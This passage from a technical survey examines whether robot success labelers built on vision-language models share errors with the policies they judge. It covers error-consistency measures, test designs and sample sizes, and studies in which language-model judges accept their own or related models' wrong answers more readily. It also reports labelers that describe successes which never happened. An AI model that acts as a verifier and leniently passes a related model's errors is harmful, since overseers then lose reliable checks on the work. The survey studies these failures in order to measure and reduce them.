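CAPA can therefore provide information beyond kappa only if both models supply usable probabilities. Many VLM labelers can report a probability for the word "success". A policy outputs movements instead, but if its output is partly random, a team can estimate a probability by running it repeatedly on the same recorded moment and counting how often it would carry on. CAPA values also need careful interpretation, because two identical models that always give 90% to the correct answer have a CAPA of 0. This happens because their outputs don't vary from case to case beyond what the chance term predicts.

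The simplest and most direct measure for a builder is the share of the labeler's errors in which the policy is wrong too. Disagreement between the labeler and the policy exposes the remaining errors.

| Measure | 10% errors each, r = 0 | 10% errors each, r = 0.5 | Use with two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 100% | None |
| Intersection over union | 5% | 38% | Only alongside the level expected by chance |
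| Error consistency (κ) | 0 | 0.5 | Good if the error rates are similar |
| CAPA, without probabilities | 0 | 0.5 | Same as error consistency |
| Share of labeler errors that the policy shares | 10% | 55% | Good; compare with the policy's overall error rate |

A report should always include four counts: cases where the labeler and policy are both right, where only the labeler is wrong, where only the policy is wrong, and where both are wrong. Readers can calculate any of the measures from these counts, except the version of CAPA that uses probabilities.

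More detailed labels make more measures useful. If the labeler says why an attempt failed (missed, dropped, wrong object), agreement when both are wrong becomes informative again, as long as the policy's behavior can be interpreted in the same detail. For progress scores, a team could compare a policy's value head with the labeler using the method from Kim and colleagues' study of résumé ratings. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences.

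### Testing on this policy's own failures

A labeler's accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular policy's failures. At r = 0.5 in the example above, the labeler is wrong in 55% of the cases the policy gets wrong but only 5% of the cases the policy gets right. A benchmark made of cases like those the policy gets right would understate the labeler's error rate on the policy's failures by a factor of eleven.

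A policy also changes the mix of failures in the log by correcting some of its own errors. If it detects a missed grasp and retries successfully, the episode ends as a success. A large share of the remaining failures are then ones the policy did not detect, which a related labeler is also most likely to miss. Failures that people stage, or that come from attaching the wrong instruction to a successful recording, are not filtered this way.

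Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that when language models grade other models, error rates should be calibrated with ground truth for each pair of model and judge. Littlewood and colleagues likewise argue that software reliability always refers to a particular environment, so test cases have to resemble those met in use. For a robot that is still learning, the environment includes the policy itself. A substantial round of training may replace old failures with new ones, so the test needs fresh episodes afterward.

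A result from Klein and colleagues suggests an economical way to run this test. They show that kappa equals the copying fraction, even when the error rates differ, if the reference model is right in exactly half the cases. With the policy as the reference, a team would collect equal numbers of failures that the policy noticed and failures that it did not. Kappa then simplifies to

κ = (false-accept rate on unnoticed failures) − (false-accept rate on noticed failures).

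If the labeler accepts 45 of 100 unnoticed failures and 10 of 100 noticed ones, kappa is 0.35, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.46. Because the team chose the proportions of unnoticed and noticed failures, the joint error rate in this sample doesn't estimate the real rate. To estimate that rate, the team has to weight each acceptance rate by how common that kind of failure is in normal operation.

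### Crossing policies with labelers

Even a high kappa on the policy's own failures could arise only because those cases are hard. To isolate the effect of the labeler and policy being related, a team needs several of each, with every labeler judging every policy's failures.

Suppose labeler A and policy A come from one model family, and labeler B and policy B from another. Labeler A accepts 40% of policy A's failures and 20% of policy B's. Labeler B's results are needed to tell whether this gap is a family effect. If labeler B accepts the same percentages, the gap arises because policy A's failures are harder to detect. If labeler B instead accepts 20% of policy A's failures and 40% of policy B's, each labeler accepts more failures from the policy in its own family. Sharing a family then multiplies the odds of acceptance by (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8), or about 2.7.

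*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template from another field. Six VLMs answered questions about medical images, and all six then judged every wrong answer without being told which model had produced it, giving 122,364 judgments of 20,394 answers. Every acceptance was therefore a false accept. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much more readily each model accepted its own errors than the other models' errors, and found this effect in all six.

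For robots, the corresponding regression would be

log-odds of a false accept = labeler + policy + task + β × related + episode + (labeler × task).

The labeler term captures how lenient a labeler is overall. The policy term captures how much a policy's failures look like successes to any labeler, and the task term captures how hard a task's outcomes are to judge. The episode term accounts for a single recording that tends to mislead all labelers, and the last term accounts for a labeler that is weak at one task, such as judging whether a drawer is fully closed. β is the effect of relatedness that remains after these terms are accounted for, and it multiplies the odds by e^β. Relatedness can be coded as yes or no, or as categories from the inventory, such as the same weights, the same vision encoder or the same family.

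Several design choices determine whether β means what it appears to mean.

The cleanest comparison would use policies trained on the same robot data with the same method, differing only in their backbones, much like Zhang and colleagues' comparison of VLMs. All the policies should also use the same arm and cameras. If the policies come from different laboratories, β may partly reflect differences in robot data.

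Every labeler should judge the same recordings, with the same views and prompt. It also helps if the labelers are about equally accurate overall. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, even after they accounted for developer and architecture, so a difference in accuracy could be mistaken for an effect of sharing a model family.

A labeler might favor the way a related policy moves, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Jin and colleagues tested for such a general preference with a separate set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Robot teams can do the same by adding successful episodes and checking whether relatedness raises acceptance more for failures than for successes. Only that difference points to shared errors.

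The ground truth should come from evidence that neither model sees, such as a scale under the box, a contact sensor in the socket, a camera that supplies no images to either model, or a person who inspects the object. It also has to be very accurate, because if it is wrong when both models are right, both are counted as wrong. Suppose that the labeler and the policy each err independently in 10% of cases and that the ground truth is wrong in 2%, also at random. The measured joint error rate is then 2.6% instead of 1%, and r appears to be 0.12 instead of zero.

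Comparing policies with each other is also difficult because each one creates its own episodes. Geirhos and colleagues require all the decision makers they compare to respond to exactly the same inputs. A team can approximate this by placing the arm in the same missed-grasp position for every policy and seeing which ones retry. Feeding one policy's recorded images to another is easier, but the second policy might never have reached that position by itself, and its response there may be atypical. Staged misses should supplement each policy's natural failures, not replace them.

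### How many failures the test needs

For estimating the false-accept rate, the number of failed episodes matters more than the total number of episodes. Fang and colleagues' labeler made no errors on 100 cases, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3%. If only 30 of those cases had been failed episodes, the false-accept rate could have been as high as about 10%.

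The estimates below assume that a labeler accepts 20% of failures from a policy it is unrelated to. The estimates for comparisons also assume two policies and two labelers, arranged as in the example with A and B, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

| Aim | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate one labeler's false-accept rate to within 10 points | About 60 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | About 250 |
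| Detect that relatedness raises it from 20% to 40% | About 40 per policy |
| Detect that relatedness raises it from 20% to 30% | About 145 per policy |

A policy that succeeds in 80% of attempts needs about 725 episodes to produce 145 failures. At the pace of Fang and colleagues' robot, that takes less than ten hours per policy, plus the time to establish the true outcomes. More labelers can judge the same recordings with little extra work. Comparisons between labelers are also more precise when they tend to misjudge the same recordings, because much of the variation between episodes cancels out.

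These figures are minimums, because they treat every failure as independent evidence. Twenty failures with the same glass in the same afternoon light may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. The usual way to obtain an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. Klein and colleagues bootstrap kappa by resampling individual trials. A robot team should resample whole sessions or groups of similar scenes, so that related failures stay together.

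Estimating kappa precisely takes a lot of data, even under good conditions. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% interval spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials, and was wider for models that were nearly always right. Small samples from very accurate models also tended to give values that were too low, because kappa is zero whenever one of the two models makes no errors in the sample. A low kappa from a few dozen mostly successful episodes therefore doesn't show that the labeler and policy err independently.

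The number of models also limits what a study can conclude. Thousands of failures from one policy and labeler that share a backbone can show precisely how that pair behaves, but not whether the behavior comes from the shared backbone or from some peculiarity of the two models. Three model families, each with one policy and one labeler, give three related pairs and six unrelated ones. That is enough to see whether the effect recurs, but probably too few to tell whether sharing only a vision encoder does as much harm as sharing the full backbone.

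## How alike related language and vision-language models err

Hundreds of language models have answered the same test questions with known answers, so researchers can measure joint errors on a larger scale than robot experiments allow. Most such studies use text, but a few test vision-language models on questions about images, which is closer to what a robot labeler does.

### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests

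Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison. They measured how often pairs of models agreed when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average rate of matching wrong answers | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

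The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. This rate is also an easy baseline to exceed, since unrelated models will make the same mistake on a question with one tempting wrong option.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models match most. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the matching rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and many models' architectures are not public. The predicted rate also rose when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm. So on Helm, two strong models from different developers would typically match more often than two average models from the same developer. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them both make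 a mistake, it is more likely to be the same one.

Some pairs of models nearly always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Llama 3.2 model that accepts images and a text-only Llama 3.1 model did so 97% of the time, which fits with the first being based on the second. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Matching errors can therefore suggest a connection that no model card mentions.

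Even a single model doesn't make all the same errors each time it runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six VLMs three times each on 300 images in which they had to follow paths and report a sequence of colors. The error consistency (κ) between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When both runs failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. These κ values are a useful reference level for a robot loop in which one network is both labeler and policy, because random sampling alone can keep κ well below 1.

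Correlations between numerical errors are easier to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so any two models' errors include the same outcome, which raises their correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities uniformly at random would have an error correlation of 0.75, so 0.77 is weak evidence that the three models forecast alike. Subtracting the same human rating from two models' progress scores creates the same problem. A robot team can avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for episodes with the same true score.

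### Three effects that raise a relative's score

Suppose a photograph shows five cups and a model answers "four". A second model from the same family might also count four. It might mark "four" as correct when asked to check it, even if it would have counted five by itself. Or it might give the first model's answers higher marks because it prefers their style, whether or not they are right.

All three effects raise the scores a model gives to related models, but they need different remedies. A preference for style makes the judge accept more answers, both right and wrong, so a stricter threshold can partly offset it. A stricter threshold helps much less with a shared mistake, because the judge may be as confident in the wrong answer as in right ones.

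Kim and colleagues isolated the first effect by using one model as the judge and treating its multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. Writing style could not affect the results because only the chosen options were compared.

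The judge scores that Goel and colleagues studied could reflect all three effects. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers used CAPA to calculate each judge's similarity to each model from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. On average, similarity and the judge's score correlated at 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine.

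One of their examples shows how large the distortion can be. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

### Self-preference once answer quality is accounted for

Research on the third effect began with the finding that language models favor their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models used as judges preferred their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with how well they recognized those summaries as their own. Li and colleagues describe a related concern, preference leakage, which arises when the model that judges a student model also generated the student's training data. In a robot loop, this would happen if the same VLM wrote the policy's training instructions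 and later labeled the policy's episodes.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference is not necessarily a bias. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment of the answer's quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using a majority vote of three other language models as the gold judgment. This excludes the judge's own vote, but the leaderboard results above give little reason to assume that three models from other developers avoid the judge's errors.

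Roytburg and colleagues identified a second confounder. A judge that can't solve a question may pick between two answers almost at random, and will then often choose its own wrong answer without favoring it. To correct for this, they took questions the judge had answered wrongly and compared the probability that it would vote for its own wrong answer over a better one with the probability that it would vote for another model's wrong answer over the same better one. They counted only the difference as self-preference. When they applied this test to reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the measured effects lost statistical significance.

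The results for individual models vary widely. On a reading comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30%, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it did not favor its own. On AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers an average of 43.5%, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction. For Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, the remainder was close to zero up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. In this family, at least, the smallest judges' apparent bias came mostly from guessing, while the larger judges did favor their own answers.

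Two other studies had different results on self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), every sign of it disappeared after the researchers excluded two judges that could barely tell good work from bad. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in all eight of the models it used to judge medical answers, though the result depended heavily on the measure. One judge, Terra, had the most negative bias of the eight in the points it gave its own answers, yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of the competition. This can happen when a strict judge gives all answers low marks but still ranks its own first.

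For a robotics team, a model's preference for answers from its own family matters more than its preference for its own answers, because the labeler and the policy are usually different models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for family preference in four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from every family chose between answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

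The researchers measured each judge's preference for its own family by comparing judges on the same family's answers, for example checking whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. All four families showed a preference, from 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average, and it did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human annotators' verdicts. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

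Much of this preference may come from familiar wording. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61%, although this association doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. The judges were also unreliable, since reversing the order of two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

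### Self-checks, family checks and outside checks

A labeler accepts or rejects a single result rather than choosing the better of two answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this kind of judgment with 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to general knowledge. A solver model answered a problem, and a verifier model marked the answer as correct or incorrect. The verifier was the solver itself, a model of a different size from the same family, or a model from another family.

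They measured the benefit of checking as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

The measure applies directly to filtering robot episodes. In the earlier example of 100 apparent successes, the gain is about 17 percentage points with a labeler that lacks the policy's blind spot and about 1 point with one that shares it.

In these experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from another family did. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

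To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' written solutions were for 24 pairs from the same family and 108 from different families. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose. A measured difference in behavior is therefore a more reliable sign that one model will catch another's errors than a difference in developer.

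The gain from self-checking may also be small because some models already check their work while writing a solution. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work has corrected the mistakes it can recognize, just as a policy's retries remove the failures it can detect. A second check would then find little, even if the model had no bias toward its own work.

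Some of the families in this study were also related to each other. Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as different families. The four models they called DeepSeek are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, made by training Qwen models on DeepSeek's outputs. Many of the "cross-family" pairs were therefore separate fine-tunes of related weights. If shared weights cause shared errors, counting these pairs as cross-family would tend to understate the advantage of an unrelated verifier. Different fine-tuning may also have been enough to make the models in those pairs useful checks on each other, but the averages are not enough to tell.

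Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, where verifying a solution can be much easier than finding it. It helped least with factual questions, where the verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver. Judging whether a gripper holds a grape is probably closer to answering a factual question, because the labeler must detect the same gap that the policy should have detected.

A model can also seem biased toward its own errors when those errors are just harder to find. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then asked each model to find the mistakes. Gemini caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs, as would be expected if it had blind spots for its own errors. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, and better on its own,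 because Gemini's mistakes were harder to find. Testing Gemini alone would have wrongly suggested that it was biased toward its own errors.

### Six vision-language models judge one another's errors

Jin and colleagues came closest to testing the mechanism that concerns robot builders, because they applied the crossed design described above to models that process images. The six VLMs were poor verifiers. When they checked their own answers to questions about medical images, their judgments were wrong about half the time, and they accepted 71% of the wrong answers.

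In the main test, all six models judged every wrong answer. In the regression, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, and the effect was statistically significant for every model.

The second test used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to check whether models have a general bias toward their own answers, which would raise acceptance of correct and wrong ones equally. In the table below, the odds come from the main test and the other columns from the second. "Extra acceptance" is how much more often, in percentage points, a model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

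| Verifier | Odds of accepting own errors, relative to others' | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.2× | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.4× | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.4× | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.5× | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.3× | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
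| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.4× | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Average | – | 17.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

On average, about 10 of the 18 extra points also appear for correct answers and could be general self-preference. The remaining 7 (95% interval 2 to 12) are specific to errors. Only three of the six models, Gemma 4, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT, showed a clear difference in percentage points between wrong and correct answers. MedGemma had the highest odds in the main test but favored its correct answers as much as its wrong ones.

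Even the 7-point difference depends on the scale. If a model already accepts 90% of other models' correct answers, it can favor its own correct answers by at most 10 points, but it has more room to favor its own wrong answers. Odds are less affected by this ceiling, and when Jin and colleagues expressed the differences as odds, none of the six was individually significant after correction for multiple tests. The study establishes that VLMs are more likely to accept their own errors, and provides moderate evidence that this is more than a general tendency to accept their own answers.

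A different experiment more strongly supports the idea that models repeat their misreadings. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the model that gave each one the same question again, without showing it the earlier answer. The models were correct only 8% of the time. In 76% of cases they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in 16% they made a different error or the result was unclear. The earlier answers can't have misled the models, which never saw them, so hiding the policy's behavior from a labeler built on the same network might not help much.

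Marking the relevant part of the picture didn't clearly help either, since it reduced the verifier's acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Giving the verifier a fact that settled the question worked better. For questions about whether an object lay to the left or right, stating the object's horizontal position raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%. Stating its vertical position, which was true but irrelevant, did not help.

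Jin and colleagues built a procedure on this result, called MirageCheck. The model answers the question afresh and identifies which visible detail would distinguish its new answer from the proposed one. It then examines the image for that detail alone, without seeing either answer, and a final step determines which answer the observation supports. Average false acceptance was 39.5%, against 58.9% for the best alternative method. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%. A narrower question can therefore make a model accept far fewer of its own errors, but most of that reduction came from rejecting more answers overall, and the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less.

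The study compared each model with all the others and didn't test for a family effect. Two of the six models, Gemma 4 and MedGemma, belong to Google's Gemma series, so each one's comparison group included a relative. If relatives also accept each other's errors, the reported odds for these two are somewhat too low.

### Unrelated models and the same difficult images

VLMs from different developers can make the same errors on images. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave 17,056 questions about everyday photographs to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked each question three times and counted a model as wrong only if it failed every time, which excludes most chance errors. For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong.

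The researchers gave no chance level, but independent errors would produce this much overlap only if each model failed on about half the questions, and the models seem to have failed much less often. When a pair did fail on the same question, GPT-5 put both errors in the same one of 12 categories, such as counting or spatial relations, in 71% to 76% of cases. This agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each category was, since a question about counting mostly leads to counting errors.

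Using only the image and the question, a small network could also predict which questions each model would get wrong. Given one question that a model missed and one it didn't, the predictor assigned the higher risk to the missed one about 80% of the time. A single predictor for all three models did about as well as three separate ones, which means much of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

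Related models seem to overlap more than unrelated ones. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much six VLMs' output probabilities changed. Depending on the model and the test, they barely changed on 40% to 97% of questions. The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 for pairs within a family and 0.37 for pairs across families. These figures measure whether models use visual evidence, which is different from whether they err, because a model can ignore a detail and still answer correctly. Still, they fit the text studies, where unrelated models overlap substantially and related ones somewhat more.

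The cause often seems to lie beyond the vision encoder. On 83 questions where the blur had little effect, a simple classifier using features from each model's encoder told blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models changed their answers in only 2% to 11% of cases. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Encoded but Unused* by tracing evidence for objects and their attributes through the layers of two VLMs. They estimate that the necessary evidence was present but not used successfully in 84% of errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

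### From answers to physical outcomes

The verifiers in these studies read answers written by other models, whereas a robot labeler usually watches a recording of an arm moving, which contains none of the policy's words. The part of family preference that comes from familiar wording therefore has no obvious counterpart in robot labeling, unless the labeler also reads a plan or caption written by a related VLM. A labeler might still favor a familiar way of moving, but the text studies don't show how strong that preference would be.

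Repeated misreading of images is more likely to carry over to robots, because the labeler and the policy both have to interpret the same scene. But Jin and colleagues' models answered and checked in the same format with unchanged weights. Action training changes a policy's backbone, and the policy may act on the arm's position and largely ignore the image. If most errors arise after the encoder, a labeler and a policy that share an encoder could also use the same visual features differently, so one might miss a gap that the other responds to.

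The tests also had answer keys, and most of their questions could be answered from the material provided, whereas a robot's cameras may not show the outcome of a task. False acceptance depends strongly on the kind of image. In Jin and colleagues' samples, it was 22 to 34 points higher for medical images than for general ones. Spotting a narrow gap between a gripper and a cup may be more like making fine distinctions in a medical scan than recognizing what is in an everyday photograph, but this is a guess.

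The numbers are still useful for planning a test. If an unrelated labeler accepts 20% of a policy's failures, using the same model as both labeler and policy might raise that rate by 17.6 percentage points, the average in Jin and colleagues' second test. About 50 failures per policy should be enough to detect that increase in a design with two policies and two labelers. If belonging to the same model family adds only 7 points, similar to the preference Awuni and colleagues measured for text, the test would need nearly 300 failures per policy.

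## Where robot success labelers fail, and whether policies inherit the same failures

FailBench is the broadest test of robot labelers so far. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 1,176 failed and 1,021 successful attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Thirteen labelers judged whether each attempt had succeeded, given its instruction and recording. Their score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. A labeler that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

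The best labeler, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources, and Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.75. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking tied for third at 0.69. Scores also varied widely from one source to another:

| Source | Attempts | Average of 13 labelers | Best labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | A person drove the arm and made deliberate mistakes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| UR5-Fail | A policy picked, placed and pushed objects | 0.66 | 0.84 |
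| ArmnetBench | A policy stacked, inserted, clipped and folded | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| RH20T | People drove several kinds of arm through many skills | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| REASSEMBLE | A person drove an arm that assembled small parts | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Labelers did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. They did little better than chance when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the deciding evidence may occupy a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole workspace. Showing labelers the REASSEMBLE attempts from three cameras did not solve the problem. However, this explanation is based on reading examples. The sources differ in robots, cameras and tasks, and nobody has yet labeled every attempt by the kind of evidence it requires.

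### Successes that never happened

Lee and colleagues published three episodes that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, scored incorrectly on a scale of 1 to 5. In the first, the gripper ended up beside a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the episode a 5. In the second, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave the episode a 2. In the third, the gripper was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, but the model gave the episode a 5.

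Lee and colleagues then had the model describe each video. It correctly identified the drawer, its handle and a can of green beans in the background. But it described the first video as showing the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. The recording doesn't clearly show either. Its description of the second video ended with the gripper about to grasp. The model seems to have recognized the scene and then filled in a typical course of events.

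The closed drawer case closely resembles the running example of a gripper that closes beside an object, but it arose without a shared backbone. The policy in those experiments processed images with ResNet-34, a small network unrelated to Gemini.

Navasardyan and colleagues found similar mistakes in the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B. In one recording, an apple falls on the way to a bowl and never reappears, but the model's written check describes it as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, the reasoning leaves unresolved whether a toy is in a drawer or only at its edge, yet the model marks the attempt as a success. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so too little reasoning does not explain the errors.

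The earlier claim that labelers generally lean toward "success" is based on cases like these. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, mostly from this one model, and describe the lean as an impression from examples rather than a statistical result. A rough check using FailBench's error overlaps gives a different answer for Gemma.

### Specialist and newer labelers

FailBench included five labelers that other teams had trained to detect robot failures. All five scored below the general-purpose models they started from, though two did so by a negligible margin. The gap was larger for RoboReward-8B and ViFailback-8B, which averaged 0.62 and 0.59, against 0.68 for their shared base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

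High scores in the specialists' own papers can hide this weakness. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy was 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a labeler that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. A labeler's average error can also fall without the labeler getting better at separating successes from near misses. Training reduced RoboReward's average error on its own benchmark from 0.89 to 0.67 points on the five-point scale, but on the attempts that FailBench drew from that benchmark, RoboReward and its base model both had a balanced accuracy of 0.71.

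Newer models show a similar gap between robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter labeler and compared it with its base model and general-purpose models on two sets of recordings. The first set came from SO-101 arms, a low-cost type that appears in RoboJev's training data, and the second came from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that are absent from that data.

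| Labeler | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 arms (268 attempts) | Balanced accuracy, unfamiliar setups (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Its base model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The first two labelers saw ten frames plus the final view from any other camera, while the last three saw only four. The general-purpose models also did much better on the SO-101 arms, so those attempts were probably easier as well as familiar to RoboJev. On unfamiliar setups, specialist training gave no advantage over the base model.

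Chen also warns of errors that several labelers may share. Part of RoboJev's training set consists of 10,216 episodes that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled the same way with high confidence, minus any on which Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed. This filter removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all three make.

### How an answering habit creates overlap

FailBench measures how much two labelers' errors overlap using intersection over union, the share of their combined errors that both made. The average over all 78 pairs of labelers is 0.28. Excluding two specialists that almost always answered "failure", all eleven remaining labelers misjudged the same 59 attempts. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such attempt. The benchmark's labels may be wrong for a few of these attempts, since the researchers checked only about a quarter of the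 benchmark by hand.

At first sight the overlaps follow no family pattern:

- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, both from Google, overlap at 0.27. Their error rates would produce about 0.14 by chance. But GPT-4o, from OpenAI, overlaps with them at 0.26 and 0.29.
- The 8B and 4B Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL overlap at 0.40, more than either does with any model from Google or OpenAI.
- RoboReward and ViFailback share a base and overlap at 0.59, but their overlaps with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking are only 0.19 and 0.16, slightly below the level expected by chance. The Thinking model is a sibling of their base, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which the overlap comparison leaves out.
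- The highest overlap, 0.82, is between ViFailback and RoboFAC, which started from an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct.

Much of this overlap comes from labelers' tendency to favor one answer. If two labelers never looked at the video and independently answered "failure" 95% of the time, then on 50 successes and 50 failures, both would be wrong on about 45 attempts, almost all of them successes, and at least one would be wrong on about 55. Their overlap would be 0.83. If one of them instead answered "success" 95% of the time, the overlap would fall to 0.05.

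FailBench has close matches for both situations. ViFailback and RoboFAC are the two specialists that nearly always answered "failure". RoboFAC's overlap with Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, which apparently accepted most attempts, is 0.04. In the imaginary example, analyzing successes and failures separately removes the correlation, because each labeler's errors are random within each group.

RoboFAC's habit is so strong that it can be used to estimate the other labelers' habits. Its errors are nearly the same thing as the list of 1,021 successes. If another labeler makes R false rejects and A false accepts, its overlap with RoboFAC is therefore about

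R / (1,021 + A),

and its balanced accuracy over all attempts, b, gives a second equation:

R/1,021 + A/1,176 = 2(1 − b).

Solving the two together gives these approximate rates:

| Labeler | False accepts, share of failures | False rejects, share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 50% | 20% |
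| RoboReward-8B | 17% | 65% |
| ViFailback-8B | 3% | 85% |

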